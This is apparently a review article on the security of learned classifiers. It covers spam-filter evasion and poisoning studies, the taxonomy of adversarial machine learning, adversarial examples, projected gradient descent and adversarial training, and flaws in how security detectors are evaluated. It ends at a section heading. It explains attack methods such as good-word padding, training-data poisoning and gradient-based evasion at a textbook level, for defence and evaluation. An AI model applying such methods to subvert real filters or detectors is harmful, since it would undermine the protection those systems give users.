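# How secure are learned classifiers? Criticisms of machine learning security research and the guarantees it has produced

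## What does it mean for a learned classifier to be secure?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, a malware detector sorts files into harmful and harmless ones, and an image classifier labels a photograph with a class such as "cat" or "stop sign". To build a learned classifier, engineers collect examples labeled with the correct class and run a training algorithm that fits a sorting rule to them, rather than writing the rule by hand. Machine learning security, also called adversarial machine learning, is the study of what happens when someone tries to make a learned classifier give the wrong answer, and of how to build classifiers that resist such attempts.

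### What a filter learns and what it takes for granted

Spam filters of the early 2000s show the mechanism well because their arithmetic is so simple. The programmer Paul Graham reported in 2002 that a filter combining the spam probabilities of single words missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 (Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, describes little more machinery than that). The standard version is the naive Bayes filter. During training it counts how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, and gives the word a weight:

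weight = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

To judge a new message, the filter adds up the weights of the words in the message, plus a constant for how common spam is overall, and compares the total with a threshold. The weight is positive for "Viagra" and negative for a colleague's name. Any classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold is a linear classifier.

Other classifiers compute more complicated functions but are trained in much the same way. A loss function measures how wrong each answer is, and the algorithm looks for the function with the lowest average loss on the training examples. We can infer something about tomorrow's email from a low loss on old email only if we assume stationarity, which means that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right, depends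 on the same assumption.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls the breakdown of stationarity, the assumption that the data's distribution stays the same, the crux of the problem. Data change over time even without an attacker, and regular retraining can handle some of this drift. An attacker is worse because the attacker changes the data in response to the classifier, as a spammer does when rewriting messages to get past a filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that methods for drift let the data change but do not let the change depend on the classifier.

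The resulting errors are either false negatives, which let harmful inputs through, or false positives, which block harmless ones. How many of each occur in practice depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are harmful.

### The spam years

Spammers were attacking learned classifiers before academics studied such attacks. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) saw only two ways to get past a Bayesian filter, adding innocent words or using fewer incriminating ones, and reported that spammers were trying both. He was not very worried, because he had argued earlier that the most innocent words in anyone's mail are friends' names and work jargon, which a spammer has no way to find out.

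John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile spam filter, tested this for a talk at MIT in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that when he padded a short spam with random words, only 0.04% of the messages got through. He then gave the attacker feedback by sending one user 10,000 spams, each with random words and a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when it loads. He trained a second filter on the words from the delivered messages and found a small set of words that could get a spam past the first filter. Blocking remote images stops this attack, but there were other ways to learn a recipient's private vocabulary. In a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) added that he had looked at uncommon words appearing around his own address online, and that his filter treated about 40% of them as purely innocent. This method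 worked less well than the web bug, but it does weaken Graham's argument.

Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest between spammer and filter as a formal game. The spammer loses utility for each change to a message and gains utility for each spam that gets through, so the spammer looks for the changes that lose the least utility while bringing the message under the filter's threshold. They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams, but it missed all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each. They then built a filter that also estimates the probability that an innocent-looking message is a disguised spam, and this filter missed 93.

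The apparently complete recovery depends on the spammer behaving as predicted. In the model, both sides know each other's costs, and the spammer optimises against the old filter, not suspecting that it has been replaced. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, it never settled. Words that helped spam get past the filter in one round became suspicious in the next and useful again in the one after.

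It was also generous to assume that a spammer has perfect knowledge of the filter. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) assumed instead that the spammer could only send test messages and observe which ones the filter blocked. The target filters had learned from 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attack needed a median of 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against a maximum entropy filter (logistic regression, another linear classifier). Finding those changes took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. These medians exclude the runs in which the attack never got started, 16.3% and 27.6% respectively. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer false negatives, but took fewer word changes to fool, so accuracy on ordinary mail was a poor guide to resistance.

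Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that a spammer can get messages past a filter without any feedback from it. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Words that are common in news or Usenet text but rare in spam worked much better, and 150 or fewer were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. When the spammer could send test queries to the filter, 30 words were enough.

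In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu made 1,000 variants of a short spam by adding 100 common English words to each. The filter SpamBayes passed 943 of them as legitimate, while another filter, CRM114, passed none. Graham-Cumming notes that the test messages had very little header information. Real filters rely heavily on headers, so the 943 figure may overstate how vulnerable SpamBayes is.

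### Three axes

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) moved the discussion beyond spam by sorting attacks on any learning system along three axes. Their running example is a network intrusion detector, and their 2010 article gives email examples.

**Influence** is about whether the attacker can affect training. Suppose a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts single words cannot tell the two apart. If it trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, the sales pitch may get through later. Barreno and colleagues call this a causative attack. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for mistakes the classifier already makes, as when a spammer swaps tell-tale words for synonyms. The usual names today are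 poisoning attack, for one that alters the training data, and evasion attack, for one that alters inputs after training. (Spam researchers of the time used "poisoning" for both, which makes the older papers confusing.)

**Security violation** separates integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs through, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. In an availability attack on a spam filter, the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. The filter trains on it, learns to associate those words with spam, and starts marking legitimate mail as spam. Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable in this way.

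**Specificity** ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. The stuffed spam is indiscriminate because it affects all of a victim's mail. A targeted variant aims at one expected message, such as a competitor's bid. In the same 2008 experiments, a well-informed attacker could remove the chosen message from the inbox 90% of the time.

The effort needed to poison a classifier varies widely with the attacker's goal and the set-up. Graham-Cumming tried to get spam delivered by poisoning a filter that retrained on its own classifications, and needed 341,700 extra one-word messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams through. He concluded that such poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat. That was a fair conclusion about an integrity attack, but it would have been a poor forecast for the availability attack of two years later.

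The current reference scheme is set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition of report AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It separates predictive systems, which include classifiers, from generative ones, which produce text or images. It then sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Much of the 2006 scheme remains. Influence has become the stage, training or deployment. Integrity and availability are still goals, and the new scheme adds privacy, for attacks that extract the training data or the model itself. Specificity is no longer an axis, but it still appears in the names of attack classes such as "targeted poisoning". The list of capabilities is more detailed than before and includes control of training data, labels,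 test data, the model or the source code, and the ability to query the model. A backdoor attack usually needs control of both training and test data, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and shows it to the classifier later.

### Secure against whom?

A classifier is secure only relative to a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives the version that most of the field uses.

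The attacker's *goal* specifies which violation they want to cause, on which inputs, and whether they need a particular wrong class or would accept any.

*Knowledge* covers the training data, the features the classifier uses, the learning algorithm and the parameters it has learned. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all of them. In a black-box attack, the attacker gets only the classifier's outputs. An attacker somewhere in between might collect similar data, train a substitute classifier and develop an attack on it that may also work on the real one. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something. Somebody attacking a malware detector needs at least a rough idea of which properties of a file matter, because inserting code that never runs, for example, has no effect on a detector that monitors what programs do when they run.

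The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Assuming such a well-informed attacker fits the custom in computer security, which Barreno and colleagues follow, of erring towards overestimating the attacker.

*Capability* is what the attacker can change. A malware author can rewrite a file but has to keep the program working. The classifier works in feature space, on numbers computed from an object, while the attacker has to work in problem space and produce a real file, packet or web page that yields those numbers.

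Figures from different papers are also hard to compare because their threat models differ. In Dalvi's experiment, an attacker with full knowledge of the filter could add at most 20 words, while in Lowd and Meek's, an attacker who had to learn about the filter by experiment needed a median of 23 changes.

### From words to pixels

Biggio and Roli date the first work on machine learning security to the spam papers of 2004, and by 2007 the field had a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. They call the common belief that it began in 2014, with the discovery that deep neural networks misclassify images after changes too small to notice, the primary misconception about the subject. The survey by Barreno and colleagues includes a still earlier result, a 1993 theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li on malicious errors in training data. The theorem implies that an attacker who controls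 a fraction e/(1 + e) of the examples can in general prevent a learner from getting its error rate down to e. For a target of 1% error, that is just under 1% of the data.

The method and the audience changed around 2013. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, published that year by Battista Biggio and colleagues, used the gradient, which measures how the classifier's score responds to a small change in each input, to evade detectors of malicious PDF files and to alter images of handwritten digits. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, posted in December 2013 by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that deep networks misclassified barely altered photographs. That paper introduced the term adversarial example for an input deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. Earlier spam padded with good words also fits this definition.

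Images brought a new way to limit the attacker. Dalvi's spammer could add 20 words; an image attacker gets a perturbation budget, written ε, the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. A norm measures the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm it is the largest change to any single value, so that ε = 0.1 lets every pixel move by up to 0.1. Under the ℓ2 norm it is the ordinary straight-line distance between the old input and the new one. Whether such budgets describe real attackers is a matter of dispute, but they do make the question precise. If f is the classifier, x an input, y its true class and δ the attacker's change, then

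robust error = E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ y } ]

The term 1{…} equals one when the classifier is wrong and zero when it is right. The maximum means the attacker makes the best change within the budget, chosen separately for each input, and E averages over inputs drawn from the ordinary distribution. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to the usual error rate.

We can work this out by hand for a linear classifier. Suppose its inputs are images of 28 by 28 pixels, each pixel has a value between 0 and 1, and each of the 784 weights is either 0.02 or −0.02. An image has a score of 1.2, where any score above zero means the correct class. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1 (ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞), so they lower each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raise each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1, assuming every pixel has room to move. Each change lowers the score by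 only 0.002, but together the 784 changes lower it by 784 × 0.002 ≈ 1.57. The score falls to about −0.37, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is 0.002 × √784, or 0.056, far below 1.2. Graham-Cumming's random words failed for a similar reason. Making many changes does little for an attacker unless they tend to push the classifier's output in the same direction.

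The same sum shows that no change smaller than 1.2 / 15.68, about 0.077 per pixel, can alter this image's classification, whatever method the attacker uses. This kind of guarantee is called a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the classifier's output on a given input. Deep networks have no such short formula, so finding the worst change requires a search.

### Training against the worst case

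If the worst case is what matters, one could train on it directly. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues gave this idea its standard form in 2017, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters and L for the loss, which replaces the right-or-wrong count because it has useful gradients. The attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. The defender commits to θ first, and the attacker responds with full knowledge of it. This is an important difference from Dalvi's experiment, where the defender moved last, against a spammer still trying to evade the old filter.

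Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to attempt the inner maximum. For an ℓ∞ budget it goes like this:

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeping the classifier's parameters fixed.
3. Move every input value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Project: if any value has ended up more than ε from its original, set it back to the edge of the budget. For images, also keep it between 0 and 1.
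5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and check whether the classifier now gets the input wrong. If it does not, the attacker can try again from another random start.

(The procedure increases the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but "descent" is the standard name.) On the linear example with α = 0.025, starting from the original image, the score goes from 1.2 to 0.808, 0.416, 0.024 and then −0.368, so the fourth step changes the predicted class. A fifth step would move each pixel 0.125 away from its original value, and the projection would reduce that distance to 0.1.

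Adversarial training runs this search during training. For each batch of examples, it runs PGD against the current parameters, then updates them to lower the loss on the altered inputs. With seven PGD steps, each update takes roughly eight gradient computations instead of the one needed in ordinary training. Adversarial training makes classifiers harder to fool within the budget, but they usually lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

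In a linear classifier the gradient points the same way everywhere, so PGD finds the true worst case. In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, and PGD can stall at a perturbation that is worse than those near it but not the worst within the budget. A successful attack therefore proves that an adversarial example exists, but a search can also miss one. Published papers report robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under every attack the researchers tried within the budget. Because those attacks may have missed adversarial examples, the reported figure is an upper bound on the true one. A defence can even raise the reported figure without removing a single adversarial example, by making the gradients useless for the search, which researchers call gradient masking.

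## Do reported detection rates hold outside the laboratory?

Published detection rates can be too high even when nobody is attacking the classifier, and a classifier that does badly on ordinary inputs will not do better under attack. A detector may score 99% in an experiment but perform worse once a company installs it, perhaps because the test set held far more malware than the company will see, or because the training and test data came from the same months. Researchers have measured the effects of these choices of data mostly in network intrusion detection and Android malware detection.

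### Looking for attacks in network traffic

Most intrusion detection systems look for signs of known attacks. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic deviates from it, so in principle it could catch an attack nobody has seen before. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, observed that academics had studied anomaly detection extensively but few organisations used it. They asked why machine learning worked so well for recommending products or reading scanned text but so rarely for intrusion detection.

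Part of their answer is that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. An online shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, and a spelling checker can correct a letter that text-recognition software misreads. In intrusion detection, every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can do serious damage. Attacks are also rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than correct ones.

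Normal traffic is also hard to define. The volume of data, the mix of applications and the length of connections vary widely from minute to minute, even when nothing is wrong. A detector that tolerates all this variation can miss attacks, while a stricter one raises frequent false alarms. Averages over hours or days are steadier, but a brief attack may barely change them.

Even a detector that finds real anomalies may not find attacks. A new backup program or a badly configured server is unusual but harmless, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may look ordinary. Sommer and Paxson call this the semantic gap. The detector flags activity that differs from its training data, but the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack and what to do about it.

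They did not rule out machine learning for intrusion detection, but they advised picking a narrow task and finding out why a system detects what it detects, since a good benchmark score may have little to do with attacks. Benchmark scores are still a poor guide for choosing a method. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found one comparison that puts random forests (collections of decision trees) at 99.9% accuracy, ahead of convolutional and recurrent neural networks at 98%. Another ranks deep feed-forward networks first, and a third ranks recurrent networks first. Le thinks the design of the evaluations explains these conflicting rankings better than the algorithms do, because the studies differ in every respect known to change scores by more than the gaps between the methods.

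### When 99% detection means 1% real alarms

Suppose a detector monitors 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. That makes 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 harmless events). About 1% of the 10,098 alarms are true.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, drew attention to this problem with the help of Bayes' theorem:

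P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) · P(alarm | attack) / [ P(attack) · P(alarm | attack) + P(no attack) · P(alarm | no attack) ]

The left-hand side, now usually called precision, is the share of alarms that are real. When attacks are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. In the example, perfect detection would add only one true alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be real.

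Axelsson's example was a small installation with 1,000,000 audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and perfect detection, two thirds of the alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach such a low false-alarm rate while catching at least half of the intrusions.

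Axelsson acknowledged that the input figures were assumptions, and the conclusion also depends on how people respond to alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, this installation would have about one false alarm a day, which a security officer could easily look into. Axelsson believed the officer would still soon ignore alarms if such a large share were false, but did not measure this. The conclusion is much stronger at a rate of 1 in 1,000, which gives about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

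Researchers often report detectors with a ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. Each rate is a share of one class only: malicious events for the first, harmless events for the second. Changing the proportion of malicious events therefore leaves the curve where it is. The detector in the example would sit near the top left corner, where good detectors sit, whatever the base rate:

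| Share of events that are malicious | True alarms per million events | False alarms per million events | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

A precision-recall curve plots precision, the last column, against recall, which is another name for the detection rate. The curve shows the difference between the three rows clearly, because recall is 99% in all of them but precision falls from 99% to 1%. This works only if the test set has a realistic share of malicious inputs. If it has equal numbers of harmful and harmless files, the curve will look good even when precision would be low in practice.

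### Ten pitfalls

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes ten common mistakes, including the base-rate fallacy, and checks the literature for them.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | What Arp and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the system would meet in use | Compare several estimates of the true distribution; avoid mixing incompatible sources |
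| Label inaccuracy | Some of the "correct" answers are wrong, or change later | Check samples by hand; wait until labels settle |
| Data snooping | Training draws on information that would not be available in practice | Set the test data aside early; respect dates |
| Spurious correlations | The classifier learns a shortcut unrelated to the security problem | Use explanation methods to see which features matter |
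| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test set | Tune on a separate validation set |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers do not compare the system with simpler methods | Include simple models and methods without learning |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The measure ignores the needs of the application | Choose measures close to day-to-day operation |
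| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers interpret a low false-alarm rate without asking how rare attacks are | Use precision and recall; discuss the number of false alarms |
| Lab-only evaluation | The experiment leaves out the conditions of real use | Deploy the system, or imitate those conditions closely |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the classifier itself | Assume an adaptive attacker in most cases |

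Arp and colleagues looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences, all published within ten years. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third could settle disputes. The reviewers agreed closely even before discussion (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). They gave authors the benefit of the doubt and did not count a pitfall if the authors had corrected for it or narrowed their claims.

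Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of them and data snooping in 73%. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, a lab-only evaluation or inappropriate performance measures. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls they contained.

Arp and colleagues then wrote to 135 of those authors and received 49 replies, covering 13 of the 30 papers. On average, respondents agreed with 63% of the findings. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall, and they accepted an average of 2.77, slightly below the fewest that the reviewers had found in any paper. Of the respondents, 92% thought lab-only evaluation was frequent in security papers, and 77% thought the same of the base-rate fallacy. People who answered the survey may be more self-critical than those who ignored it, and the 30 papers were chosen as representative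 examples rather than drawn at random, so the percentages describe this group of prominent papers better than they describe the whole field.

A pitfall in a paper does not necessarily change its results much, so Arp and colleagues reran experiments in four areas to see how large the effects could be.

Datasets for Android malware detection tend to mix apps from different sources. In AndroZoo, a large public collection, about 80% of apps come from Google Play, but 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app markets. A classifier can do well on such data by learning where an app comes from. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless Google Play apps first with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets and then with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. Drebin, a widely used linear detector, detected 96.4% of the malware in the first set and 84.6% in the second.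 Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so looking at accuracy alone would have missed most of the problem. One of the five features that counted most towards "harmless" was the address play.google.com.

The second case was VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerabilities in source code. In its dataset, certain buffer sizes appeared almost exclusively in code without vulnerabilities, and the network seemed to rely on such details. A linear classifier using short runs of code tokens had about one eighteenth as many parameters. When both systems had a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, the linear classifier found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets and VulDeePecker found 81.8%. The area under the ROC curve, a common summary score, was 0.986 for the linear classifier and 0.984 for VulDeePecker.

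The largest drop was in authorship attribution, where a classifier tries to identify who wrote a program. The data came from 204 contestants in a programming competition, many of whom pasted their own template into every solution, even when some of its code went unused. When Arp and colleagues deleted unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. After retraining on cleaned files, however, their accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original. The methods had relied on unused template code, but they could also learn real signs of style.

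For intrusion detection, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, an ensemble of neural networks that uses 115 features per packet, with a simple rule that counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count is unusually high or low. On a recording of an infection by the Mirai botnet, the simple rule detected 99.6% of malicious packets at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, against 88.2% for Kitsune. The recorded attack was so conspicuous that the test could not justify a complicated detector, but Arp and colleagues do not claim that counting packets would catch Mirai in a real network.

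### Training on the future

Data snooping is particularly easy to commit with malware because an ordinary way of testing classifiers, ten-fold cross-validation, causes it. Researchers split the data at random into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. This is sound if the data do not change over time. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set, whereas a detector in use has to deal with families that did not exist when it was trained.

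Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. (Estimates of the true share ranged from 6% to 18.8%.) They proposed three constraints for a realistic test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same time window. Otherwise a classifier may simply learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by noticing functions that Android added later.
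3. The test set must contain about as much malware as the detector would meet in use.

The malware detector Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 under cross-validation with 10% malware. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR / (P + R). When Drebin was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years, its score fell to 0.58. In the same comparison, the score of MaMaDroid, a detector based on the order in which apps call system functions, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

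The third constraint matters as much as the first. With 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.96 even when the training data predated the test data, so splitting by date did not expose its weakness. A program that calls every app malicious would do almost as well on such a test set, with a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95. With 10% malware in the test set, the same program's F1 would be 0.18.

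To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues compute the score month by month and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call AUT:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [ f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ) ] / 2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

Here f is the score, xₖ the k-th test period and N the number of periods. For example, monthly scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give an AUT of 0.6. Over 24 months, MaMaDroid had an AUT of 0.32, Drebin 0.58 and a deep neural network using Drebin's features 0.64. MaMaDroid therefore ranked last, although it had the highest score in the original papers. The average doesn't show that Drebin beat the neural network in the first few months, which would make Drebin the better choice for someone who retrains often.

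The ranking changed again in the extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), which used 259,230 apps and tested on four years instead of two. Drebin's score fell from 0.85 under cross-validation to 0.47 in the realistic setting, and the neural network's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Breaking the second constraint had inflated the scores in the first study, but here it lowered Drebin's score to 0.30. We therefore cannot correct an old result by subtracting a standard amount. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android figures may not apply to other kinds of malware.

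### How fast detectors age

Recent datasets cover much longer periods. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and trained four standard detectors on the apps from 2013 and 2014. LightGBM, a decision-tree method, did best on apps from those two years, missing 1.7% of the malware. It missed 51% in 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 onwards. Its F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.59 and then 0.47. False alarms also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3% of harmless apps, so the detector's main problem was failing to recognise new malware.

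About 37% of these apps are malicious, well above the estimates for Android as a whole, and the share varies from year to year. Precision and F1 depend on this share, so they do not show what a user would experience. The miss rate does not depend on it, but still varies widely between years, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points after 2018.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detector performs better over time when it uses an app's behavior rather than its code. The study recorded code features, behavior in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and the pattern of function calls for 858,859 apps. With code features, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.92 on apps from the training period to 0.40 after a moderate gap in time and 0.36 after a longer one. With behavior alone, F1 started at 0.85 and fell to 0.25 after the longer gap, where the best combination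 of sources reached 0.48. By area under the ROC curve, however, the detector using code features did slightly better after the longer gap (0.84) than after the moderate one (0.82).

These figures show how quickly a detector's training becomes outdated. Companies are unlikely to leave a detector unchanged for a decade, and a vendor that retrains regularly should do better. But retraining needs fresh labels, which take a lot of work to produce. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates of up to 10,000 new apps a day on Google Play, while an average company can examine about 80 samples a day by hand. If 9,000 of the 10,000 apps were harmless, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 90 false alarms a day, more than the analysts could check. Virus scanners can provide labels with less work, but Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that the scanners' verdicts take about a year to stabilize, so a company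 that waits for stable labels is always training on old malware.

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) surveys other responses. Some systems withhold a verdict when their confidence is low, which leaves more work for analysts. Others keep training on new samples while replaying some old ones, so that they still recognize earlier malware.

Another approach avoids training on labeled malware. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that run an app and judge what it does. One of the conventional detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% accuracy in 2017 to 62% in 2021, while the agents stayed between about 87% and 92%. The agents' recall still dropped to about 77% in 2021, partly because some malware does nothing suspicious while being observed. The comparison may also overstate the agents' advantage, because a system built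 in 2026 probably uses models trained on material from after 2021, possibly including descriptions of the malware in the test. If so, it breaks the first TESSERACT constraint in a way that is hard to detect.

### New pitfalls with language models

Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and code, make this kind of leak much harder to rule out. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, repeated the exercise of Arp and colleagues for security research that depends on such models. They reviewed 72 papers from eight leading conferences in security and software engineering, published in 2023 and 2024, for nine pitfalls:

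- training on scraped data that an attacker may have poisoned
- using labels from a language model without checking them
- data leakage, where test data end up in the training data
- training on the output of other models, which can degrade quality
- spurious correlations
- cutting off inputs that are too long for the model
- relying on a single prompt wording
- generalising from the tested models to others
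- failing to identify the exact model version

Every paper had at least one of these pitfalls. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases that the reviewers rated as present, partly present or likely present. The most common omission was the exact model version, which 73.6% of the papers did not give, and none discussed this omission. When Evertz and colleagues repeated a hate-speech experiment from a paper that named the model only as "GPT-4", one version of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%.

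Researchers measured the effect of data leakage by training a code model to detect vulnerabilities on three public datasets and adding part of the test set to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, which is more than the improvement many papers claim, and F1 continued to rise almost linearly as they added more.

It is less certain how often such leakage occurs. Evertz and colleagues rated 65% of the papers as affected, but more than half of those were only "likely" cases, in which the test data had been public before the model was trained. To look for direct evidence, they asked seven models to complete 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on changes) and 100 functions from one of the datasets. No model reproduced any of them, even approximately, so wholesale memorisation of this dataset is unlikely. A model might still benefit from having seen code it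 cannot reproduce, and Evertz and colleagues do not rule out leakage.

### What researchers can fix and what they can only disclose

Several of these mistakes take little effort to avoid. Researchers can tune thresholds on a separate validation set, add a simple baseline, split the data by date and record the exact version of a model. They can also report precision at a realistic base rate, or at several if the true one is unknown. In the survey by Arp and colleagues, 62% of respondents thought that biased parameter selection was easy to avoid, and 62% thought the same of inappropriate performance measures. Only 46% thought so of the base-rate fallacy, although avoiding it takes one line of arithmetic. Researchers can also avoid an inappropriate threat model, but testing against adaptive attackers takes far more work.

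Arp and colleagues accept that researchers cannot always prevent sampling bias, inaccurate labels and lab-only evaluation. Nobody has a random sample of all the malware in circulation, and testing on a live network may violate people's privacy. Even studies that expose other pitfalls have these problems. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four virus scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out those in between, about 13% of the collection. The newer Android datasets follow the same rule. Yet Arp and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *TESSERACT*, warn against removing uncertain cases from test data, since a deployed detector has to judge those apps too. The scores reported above may therefore be too high both before and after the drops.

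Outsiders often cannot find out what data a company trained its language model on. Evertz and colleagues recommend testing on data from after the model's training cut-off where possible, and otherwise comparing results before and after that date. They say researchers cannot always remove the risks of poisoned web data, leakage and spurious correlations, but should at least discuss them.

Repeating an experiment under different assumptions, as Arp and colleagues did with the two sources of malware, is more useful than a sentence about limitations, which does not show how wrong a result might be. Kamol and colleagues publish the number of scanners that flagged each app, so others can do the same for labels by changing the threshold.

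Other researchers can do such checks only if they have the code and data. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Olszewski and colleagues of 744 papers on AI in security. Only 298 came with code or other materials, and only 20% of the code tested gave the published results. Heye and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to look for seven of the ten pitfalls in a paper's text, and report an F1 above 0.92 on the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues had reviewed. This score calls for some caution because 90% of those papers have at least some sampling bias, so a program that reported it in every paper would score about 0.95 for that pitfall.

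## Do small input changes describe what an attacker can do?

Research on adversarial examples nearly always assumes an attacker who receives an input drawn at random from the ordinary data and can change it within a budget ε, measured by an ℓp norm such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences and called them the standard rules. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), which is about models that control robots, still calls an ℓ∞ budget the "field-standard threat model".

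The rules make experiments easy to run and compare, since anyone can compute a norm. They also save labeling, because if no change smaller than ε can turn a cat into something else, researchers can count every cat picture altered by less than ε as a cat without anyone checking it. Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce this way of measuring robustness, also co-wrote the 2018 critique. According to the critique, he and his co-workers had meant the measure as a toy problem and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones.

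### Who needs an invisible change?

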